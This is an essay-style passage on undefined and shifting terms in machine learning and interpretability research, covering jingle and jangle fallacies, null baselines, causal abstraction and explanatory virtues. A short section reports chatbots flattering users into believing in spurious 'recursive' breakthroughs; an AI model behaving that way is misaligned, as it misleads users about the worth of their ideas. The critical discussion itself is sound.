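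Haklay and colleagues measured what is nominally the same kind of head in yet another way, by how often the previous token gets the most attention. For example, one head might always give the previous token 40 per cent of its attention and spread the rest thinly, while another gives it 90 per cent in 42 per cent of cases and none otherwise. The two heads score almost the same on Trott's average, 0.40 and 0.38, but 100 and 42 per cent on Haklay and colleagues' measure. Researchers have to agree on which of these heads counts as a previous-token head before they can say whether such heads also appear in a new model.

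Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon analyse every new model from scratch, people would still need such a theory to describe how those models resemble one another and differ. When an automated analysis of a new model gives a surprising result, a prediction of what should have carried over also helps researchers decide whether to suspect the model or the tool.

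## When a term has no published or stable definition

Trott measured previous-token heads differently from Haklay's team, but readers can discover this because both published their measures. Readers can't compare many other terms this way. Some have no definition, or one that a company keeps private. Others change meaning from paper to paper, or are everyday words, such as "understand", used for a technical quantity.

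### Four situations

The inventors of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's activations during training, said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", or changes in the distribution of those activations. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that the inventors never specified how to measure such a change. Suppose a neuron's activations average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One training method moves the average to 1, while another leaves the average alone and triples the standard deviation. Which method causes more shift depends on whether one measures the average or the spread. Other researchers still repeated the explanation as well known, although some later work suggests that it is wrong. Steinhardt admits that he also used a term, "coverage", to explain results without defining it.

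A definition that exists only inside a company is harder to document, because outsiders usually learn of it only if the company publishes it. None of the cases covered so far is a clear example, but that is little evidence about how common such definitions are. The closest may be a claim on IBM's website, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". A customer could not tell from the claim whether IBM had an internal test for this.

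The meaning of "deconvolution" has shifted. Convolution replaces each number in a list with a weighted sum of that number and its neighbours. For example, adding each pair of neighbours in the list 2, 3, with a zero at each end, gives 2, 5, 3. Deconvolution originally meant undoing this to recover 2, 3. In deep learning, the word came to mean a transposed convolution, which in this example adds neighbours in 2, 5, 3 without the extra zeros and gives 7, 8. This restores the list's original length but not its numbers. Lipton and Steinhardt found that a new paper might use the word in either sense. In circuit research, the meaning of "completeness" has similarly shifted from searching over many subsets of a circuit to deleting the whole circuit once.

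Lipton and Steinhardt's examples of borrowed psychological words include "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior", which both name components of proposed models. "Introspective awareness" and "global workspace" are also borrowed psychological terms, but the researchers who used them for language models published criteria that others could dispute. Even when a borrowed word has a definition, readers may rely on its everyday meaning instead.

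### Names that express a hope

The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the best-known warning about such names. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he describes a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher is assuming what he has yet to show, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He recommended that the researcher call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

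One name he criticized was "General Problem Solver", given to an early AI program. According to a passage quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he thought the name had caused "needless excitement and distraction" and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He added that by 1976 the abbreviation GPS had become "colorless". A grand name does less harm once everyone knows what the program does, but by then the excitement may have influenced years of work.

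The essay also ridicules a habit that does not depend on names. As Paine (2009) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a researcher identifies the faults of one version of a program and then behaves as if the next version already existed. This discourages others from doing the work. McDermott admitted making the mistakes he described.

His advice applies well to the labels on dictionary items. A researcher who knows an item as "references to coffee" has little reason to check whether it also responds to coffins, while one who knows it only by number has to look at what activates it. Pearson-Vogel's team followed the same principle in proposing "concept-specific intervention reporting" in place of "introspection". But a paper full of code numbers is hard to read, so neutral names are more useful for checking an argument than for presenting it.

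Lipton and Steinhardt updated the warning for machine learning. They use "suggestive definition" for a new technical term that has a suggestive everyday meaning. They say such a term is hard to undo because later researchers must either adopt it or replace it, and both choices confuse readers. They also object to overloading, in which an established term acquires a second meaning, because it can hide a lack of progress. For example, "reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but researchers now use the term for accurate predictions on particular datasets. Finally, they criticise technical arguments that rely on words with several meanings, which Marvin Minsky called "suitcase words", and they give "interpretability" as one example.

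Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their paper for a workshop debate and chose the examples by hand, mostly from their own work and that of established researchers they admired. The examples show that good researchers make the mistakes the paper describes, but not how often. They only speculate that these mistakes are becoming more common.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have had names for two of these errors for about a century. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the "jingle" fallacy to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the "jangle" fallacy to Truman Kelley in 1927. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two different things because it has two names. Kelley's example was "intelligence"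 and "achievement".

Jangles can be blatant. *Tortured phrases* (2021) documents published articles that replace standard terms word by word with synonyms, so that "deep neural network" becomes "profound neural organization" and "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". A search for the standard term will miss these articles.

Interpretability researchers sometimes use one term for different things and sometimes use different terms for the same thing, and fixing one problem can cause the other. Using "feature" both for the units of a learned dictionary and for whatever a model really represents can lead readers to assume the two are the same, which is the jingle fallacy. Leask's team avoided this by calling the units "latents", but a newcomer may now think that latents and Anthropic's features are different kinds of object. A second name is worth this risk if its users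 explain how it relates to the first.

Hanfstingl and colleagues blame both fallacies mainly on a vague connection between theories and the procedures researchers use to test them. They also argue that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, fail to detect the problem. They propose looking for jingles where studies with the same specifications get different results, and for jangles where different specifications give suspiciously similar ones. Nobody has yet built a detector that does this, and it would raise false alarms. For example, two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn different dictionaries, even though "dictionary" means the same thing for both.

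### Frameworks written with chatbots

Someone who develops a whole vocabulary in conversation with a chatbot may lack the colleagues who would usually ask a laboratory researcher what a new term means. By July 2025, Raemon, a moderator of LessWrong, reported 10 to 20 new users a day who claimed to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a post written that month at Raemon's request, describes users who believe they have found a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion".

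*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, September 2025) lists words that often appear in supposed breakthroughs of this kind, including "fractal", "quantum", "coherence" and "emergent", along with newly invented terms. In a reply to a commenter, eggsyntax identified a more basic fault, that the ideas were often sets of "fuzzy descriptive claims" whose terms were too imprecise to yield any concrete claim about the world.

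The July post explains why a chatbot may encourage this. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and the models are very good at inferring what a particular user wants. Someone who writes like a researcher on the verge of a discovery gets the enthusiasm of a researcher's assistant in a film. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't help, because a chatbot that condemns everything is no better at telling good ideas from bad ones. A similar process could make an invented term seem meaningful, since a chatbot may use "recursive coherence" fluently in its next answer where a colleague might ask for an example.

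These accounts describe the chatbots of 2025, and Raemon's figure is one moderator's rough estimate. The list of suspicious words is also not a reliable filter. "Emergent" appears in the titles of both Lindsey's study of introspection and Lederman and Mahowald's response to it, and "residual stream" must once have sounded as strange as anything on the list. Eggsyntax also insists that a chatbot's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

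### The forums' rules

LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI-written text on 24 March 2025, according to Gwern's *LLM acceptable use policy*. Under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, writers had to add significant value to a model's text and vouch for everything in it. They also had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. A later note on the page bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

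By March 2026 the moderators had replaced most of these rules. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires writers to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. Software was already rejecting new users' posts that scored too high on a test for AI text. The moderators extended this test to established users and lowered the threshold.

The policy is based on the idea that a post is testimony. If a reader asks why the writer is so confident of a claim, the writer should not have to answer that a model wrote it and that it seems doubtful on reflection. The argument also applies to vocabulary, because writers who did not choose a term may be unable to explain what it excludes.

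Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, objected that the policy would require him to label several widely read posts as AI output. He often dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that their detector had scored them at zero. Another moderator wanted AI text set apart more strongly, displayed more like a quotation.

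The policy gives no usable definition of "substantially" edited. The footnote to the term reads "We'll know it when we see it", and the announcement does not give the detector's threshold, so the moderators' working definition is partly private. Secrecy may be sensible, since a published threshold would help people write text that scores just below it, but honest writers have to guess what counts as substantial.

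These rules may reduce the number of chatbot-written frameworks, but they only check for chatbot authorship. A person can also write a framework whose terms mean nothing, and the detector will not flag it, so moderators still have to judge its quality.

SocArXiv, an online archive for social science papers, took a blunter approach. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that it turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators while they prepared a policy. It made case-by-case exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. A pause like this also shuts out researchers whose terms are clear.

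### How the harm spreads

Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe because it has high "recursive coherence", and the model then leaks a user's data. If there is no procedure for measuring coherence, the developer can say it must have been low at that moment. The developer can still cite good behaviour as support, so no behaviour can count against the claim. If the developer had defined high coherence as giving the same answer to at least 95 of 100 rewordings of a question, a leak by a model that passed this test would count against the claim.

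Researchers who adopt an undefined term may use it for different measurements. Suppose one paper reported Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate for Llama 3.1 405B, 31.7 per cent, as the model's rate of "introspection", and another used their rate for naming the concept, 12.9 per cent. A reviewer might see a contradiction. Averaging the two figures would give 22.3 per cent, which measures neither detection nor naming.

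Private vocabularies also prevent pooling, because studies that never use the same measure cannot be combined. *A Fragmented Field*, an analysis of 30 years of records from psychology, found thousands of new constructs and measures every year. Most of the measures were used very few times, and the fragmentation was getting worse. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who complained in 1995 that jingles suggest agreements that do not exist and jangles lead people to reinvent old ideas under new labels.

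Vague terms do the most practical damage when they reach people who have to make decisions. A hospital choosing a program to read its medical records could have tested a claim that Watson correctly answers nine out of ten questions about unseen records, but not a claim that it "understands context". IBM's scientists presumably knew that Watson did not understand text as people do, but Mitchell argues that such shorthand can mislead the public and even influence how experts think about their own systems.

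Regulators face the same difficulty when researchers borrow legal terms. Lipton and Steinhardt cite criticism of fairness research that uses "disparate impact", a complex legal doctrine, as the name for a simple equation about group statistics. Suppose a lender's program approves 30 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, choosing the most creditworthy in one group and at random in the other. The program satisfies an equation that requires equal approval rates, but a regulator could still have good reason to object.

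If a company says that it found no active "deception features" in its model, a buyer or other outsider who wants to check the claim needs to know what counts as a deception feature and have access to the private weights and dictionary. An independent auditor could check it under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the definition stays fixed when the company dislikes the result.

### When loose words are justified

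Researchers often have to name something before they understand it. McDermott mocked wishful names, but he also wrote in the abstract of *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that pursuing weird ideas is "the only way to make progress". Lipton and Steinhardt also accept intuitions that nobody can yet state formally. A commenter on eggsyntax's post wrote that people can do science without a specific hypothesis, for instance by making observations or building equipment. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had fooled themselves would use this as an excuse.

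Exploratory research can be worthwhile before its terms have settled definitions. "Feature" had none in 2022, and requiring one might have delayed the work on autoencoders that later exposed the differences between the term's meanings. Writers can also keep speculation separate from results. The paper that introduced dropout compares the technique at length with sexual reproduction, but Lipton and Steinhardt praise it for confining the comparison to a "Motivation" section, where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding.

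A loosely used term needs a definition once someone uses it to make a claim that requires a yes-or-no answer or a number. The inventors of batch normalisation could have offered "internal covariate shift" as a loose intuition, but once they claimed to reduce it, they needed to give readers a way to measure it. Cammarata could adopt the working hypothesis that neurons are "clean" without a rule for counting clean ones, but the estimate of 90 per cent required such a rule. The rule can be provisional. Gurnee's team published their limit on the number of J-lens vectors, so others can change it and check whether the results hold.

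A company that sells a product has much less justification for using terms without a stable definition, because its customers are not taking part in the exploratory research. If it cannot yet define "understands" or "safe", it can still describe its tests and report the results.

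## How to tell whether a framework explains more than its labels

A term can have a clear, published definition and still add nothing to what people already know. Suppose a laboratory says that the "coherence" of a language model's answers explains the model's mistakes, and publishes a formula for coherence. Outsiders can calculate the score, but they still have to find out whether it explains more about the mistakes than existing measures do.

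Six questions can help. Each has a source or a close relative in the literature, but combining them into one set is a synthesis:

1. Can a stranger compute the term from its definition? Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of the qualities they want in an explanation mathematically, so that different people can compare explanations in the same way.
2. If a neutral symbol replaces the name, which predictions remain? McDermott gave this advice about the parts of a program. Applying it to a whole theory is a synthesis.
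3. Does the framework predict anything that older terms do not? Ayonrinde and Jaburi value "fruitfulness", an explanation's success on observations its inventors did not yet have. Requiring that older terms could not have predicted them is stricter, and is also a synthesis.
4. Does it report nothing on a null baseline? Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put this question to methods that highlight the important pixels in an image.
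5. Does it beat a stated rival? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.
6. Do interventions come out as the framework says? Joshi and colleagues set out which claims an intervention can support.

### A score that adds nothing

Let the coherence of an answer be the share of 20 rewordings of the question to which the model gives the same answer, and call it low if it is below 90 per cent. The older measure is output uncertainty: an answer is uncertain if the model gave it a probability below 80 per cent, and otherwise confident. The laboratory tries both measures on 1,000 questions, of which the model gets 200 wrong. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

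The headline result looks good, because 28 per cent of low-coherence answers are wrong and only 12 per cent of high-coherence ones. But 30 per cent of uncertain answers are wrong and 10 per cent of confident ones, so the old measure predicts errors at least as well and needs no rewordings. To see whether the two work better together, the laboratory sorts the answers by both:

| | Low coherence | High coherence |
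|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 135 of 450 wrong (30%) | 15 of 50 wrong (30%) |
| Confident | 5 of 50 wrong (10%) | 45 of 450 wrong (10%) |

Within each row, coherence makes no difference. Someone who checks 300 uncertain answers would expect to find 90 errors, whether or not they also use coherence to choose which ones to check. Coherence predicts errors only because most low-coherence answers are also uncertain.

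The same headline figures could also come from a useful score:

| | Low coherence | High coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 108 of 300 wrong (36%) | 42 of 200 wrong (21%) |
| Confident | 32 of 200 wrong (16%) | 18 of 300 wrong (6%) |

All four headline percentages are unchanged, but coherence now separates better answers from worse ones within each row. Checking the 300 answers that are both uncertain and low in coherence finds 108 errors instead of 90. The gap of 15 percentage points in the first row is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is about

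√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/300 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.042,

or 4 points. With a tenth as many questions the standard error would be about 13 points, and the gap would mean little.

Even the second table does not show that coherence is a separate property of the model. Output uncertainty on a single wording may be noisy, and 20 more answers might help just by averaging out the noise. A fairer comparison would use the average output uncertainty over the same 20 rewordings. If that also led to 108 errors, "coherence" would be a new name for a more careful measurement of output uncertainty.

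If the score is renamed Q, the prediction that answers with low Q are more often wrong is unchanged. But nothing then suggests that the model's thoughts are coherent, because the formula measures only whether its answers agree. A program that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question has a perfect Q without having any thoughts.

### Where there is nothing to find

The program that always answers "B" is a null baseline for the claim that coherence measures good thinking. Adebayo and colleagues built two kinds of null baseline for saliency maps. For one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. For the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. This network memorised the labels, with over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

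If a method produces much the same map for the normal network and the altered one, the map cannot explain what the normal network learned. For example, an explanation of how a network diagnoses medical scans should change if the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

Guided backpropagation, a method known for its attractive pictures, produced nearly the same maps after the team randomised the weights. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the network's score, changed substantially. Some methods' maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using the network. People could not reliably spot the problem by eye. One method's map still showed a bird's outline after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative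 values separately, had dropped to zero almost at once.

A null baseline can mislead. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. The two maps can therefore match even if the method works correctly.

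Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct saliency map would differ between a trained network and a random one. In one task, a network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both pictures in the random one. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the network it explains, but doubt that this requirement is strong enough to show which method is better.

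### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to track the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. If a scan covered 10,000 places and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 would appear to respond by chance.

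Probes trained on a language model with random weights can tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this effect, because the model's activations still carry information about the words in the review. Autoencoders can also find features that look interpretable in an untrained network.

The paper therefore compares the trained network with many randomised copies, using the same method on each. With B copies, the p-value is

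p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1).

If the trained network beats all 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In a test with 100 randomised copies of BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than their randomised counterparts only in the middle layers.

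The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the vectors for the individual tokens and survives a pass through random layers. What the test measures therefore depends on the choice of null. In another experiment, on geographic location, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers still accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that, so they contribute something, but comparing them with guessing would have greatly overstated how much.

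Beating a random network is still a low bar. The coherence score might pass that test easily and lose to output uncertainty. The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires researchers to state three things: the questions that the explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and the way they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation is then

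average, over the questions, of the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer.

For a circuit, the question might be what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is removed. The candidates would be all possible circuits, and the distance would be the difference between two sets of output probabilities. Researchers would report the remaining error, how much the result varies with seeds and data, which nulls it beats, and whether other explanations do equally well. If several explanations do equally well, they would report the whole set as the finding.

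Under this scheme, researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers can see the choice. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them.

### Interventions and the choice of mapping

Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, to illustrate which claims an intervention can support. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the result supports the claim that this intervention works under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new way of getting around the model's safeguards. The claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular request is stronger still, and needs evidence about that run.

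The laboratory with the coherence score could train its model to answer rewordings consistently. If average coherence rose but the model still got 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong, coherence would be a warning sign, not a cause of accuracy. The model might have learned to repeat its mistakes.

Interventions can also succeed too easily. Under causal abstraction, a theory behind much work on circuits, a network implements an algorithm if someone can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps so that interventions on both have matching effects. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that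 solves the task.

The proof also assumes that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which holds for text, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Every layer must give different inputs different states, and must have some state that leads to each possible output. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can recover the exact input from the layer's state, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select a state that makes the later layers produce that answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the mapping performs.

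Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained mappings between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, which checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and outputs the other person's name. Flexible mappings scored 100 per cent on networks with random weights, and also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. In a small network for comparing pairs of inputs, a flexible mapping scored over 80 per cent before any training.

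Researchers have two partial defences. The first is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest model that Sutter's team tested (410 million parameters), these came close to a perfect score only after training, roughly as the model learned the task. Restricting mappings this way is reasonable if the network stores the relevant information linearly, but there is good evidence that networks store some things in other ways. Sutter and colleagues found no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. The second defence is to test the mapping on new material. The flexible mapping scored poorly on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training.

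Philosophers have long faced this problem. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many of them that they needed stricter criteria for when a physical system carries out a computation, because otherwise almost any object could count as running almost any program. The paper uses causal abstraction to supply such criteria, and acknowledges that which mappings to allow is closely related to what the system represents.

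The result also affects what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. In their terms, a behaviourally faithful explanation only has to give the same outputs as the network, while an explanatorily faithful one must also match the network's activations layer by layer. Someone has to choose which activations correspond to which steps in the explanation, and without limits on that choice, a match is weak evidence for the explanation.

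### Explanatory virtues

Several explanations may pass all these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing among them by "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary" the most important.

The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who uses the seasons as an example. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld each year. The myth makes a testable but false prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once. Replacing Demeter with a neutral symbol, or with another god and another grievance, would leave that prediction unchanged. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. This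 correctly implies that Australia has winter during the Greek summer, and changing the tilt or the orbit would change the predictions.

Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observations. The formula needs a stricter reading than this, since exchanging one goddess for another changes neither term and so does not increase the total.

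Unification also has a formula. Suppose two events each have a probability of ½. An explanation that treats them as unrelated gives a probability of ¼ to both happening. An explanation in which a common cause makes them always happen together gives ½. The second explanation gains log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit for connecting them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit researchers neglect unification, because they usually explain one behaviour at a time and don't ask how circuits share their parts.

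No single virtue makes an explanation good. Conspiracy theories connect many facts but require many extra assumptions. A complete list of a network's multiplications is perfectly accurate and falsifiable, but it is a poor explanation because it compresses nothing. Simplicity is also ambiguous. It can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation, and which of two explanations is simpler may depend on the definition used.

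The formulas are also harder to use than they look. An explanation such as "this head attends to the previous token" doesn't assign probabilities to observations, so another researcher would have to add assumptions before computing its accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves compare methods with a verbal rubric of three grades. The virtues they propose are a sensible guide to judgement, but they only partly pass the first of the six tests.

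Sometimes no explanatory virtue, such as accuracy or simplicity, gives a reason to choose one explanation over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally simple, and swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged, so any preference between them is arbitrary.

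A further intervention identifies the correct circuit, which a preference for simplicity could not do. If we set A to 0 while X = 1, the real system still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts gives the right answer each time.

### The case for philosophers

Some of the six questions are about meaning as much as measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers can help with them. One of its examples is "feature", which sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Distinguishing them lets researchers ask separately what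 the model represents and which of its parts represent it.

Lie detection is a more practical case. On standard philosophical accounts, lying means asserting something you don't believe, so a lie detector that reads a model's internals needs evidence of something like belief. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly, and argued that an internal state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to test whether the directions they found affected the model's output.

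Williams and colleagues also question whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. If the same holds for networks, two frameworks with different units may not conflict, and comparing them makes sense only for a stated purpose, such as controlling the output or detecting deception.

Interpretability researchers could object that they can do this thinking themselves. Williams and colleagues reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that collaboration saves people from reinventing old distinctions. Their examples, which they chose to support their case, show philosophers improving particular experiments, but don't show that researchers would have missed the same points without philosophers' help. Conceptual work also cannot replace the other tests,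 because even a clear definition of belief might not apply to anything in a language model.

### What the tests cannot decide

A new vocabulary can be useful even if it predicts nothing new. The distinction between vehicle and content predicts nothing about any network, but it prevents people from talking past each other. Treating explanations as estimates shows that probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness and interchange-intervention accuracy are all averages of the same general form, so researchers can compare their assumptions. Rejecting either idea for failing the third test would be a mistake.

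A vocabulary that reorganises known results is useful if it shortens explanations, exposes mistakes or lets people compare results they could not compare before. But its users should not count the results it reorganises as new evidence for it. A laboratory that redescribed ten known findings about uncertainty in terms of coherence would still have only ten findings.

A framework can pass every test and still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Karl Popper, hold that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. A rival theory that nobody has thought of may explain the same results, and a null baseline may leave out the case that matters. For example, the coset account of group multiplication had a stated rival and interventions that seemed to support it, but a better null baseline later showed that those interventions had never favoured cosets.
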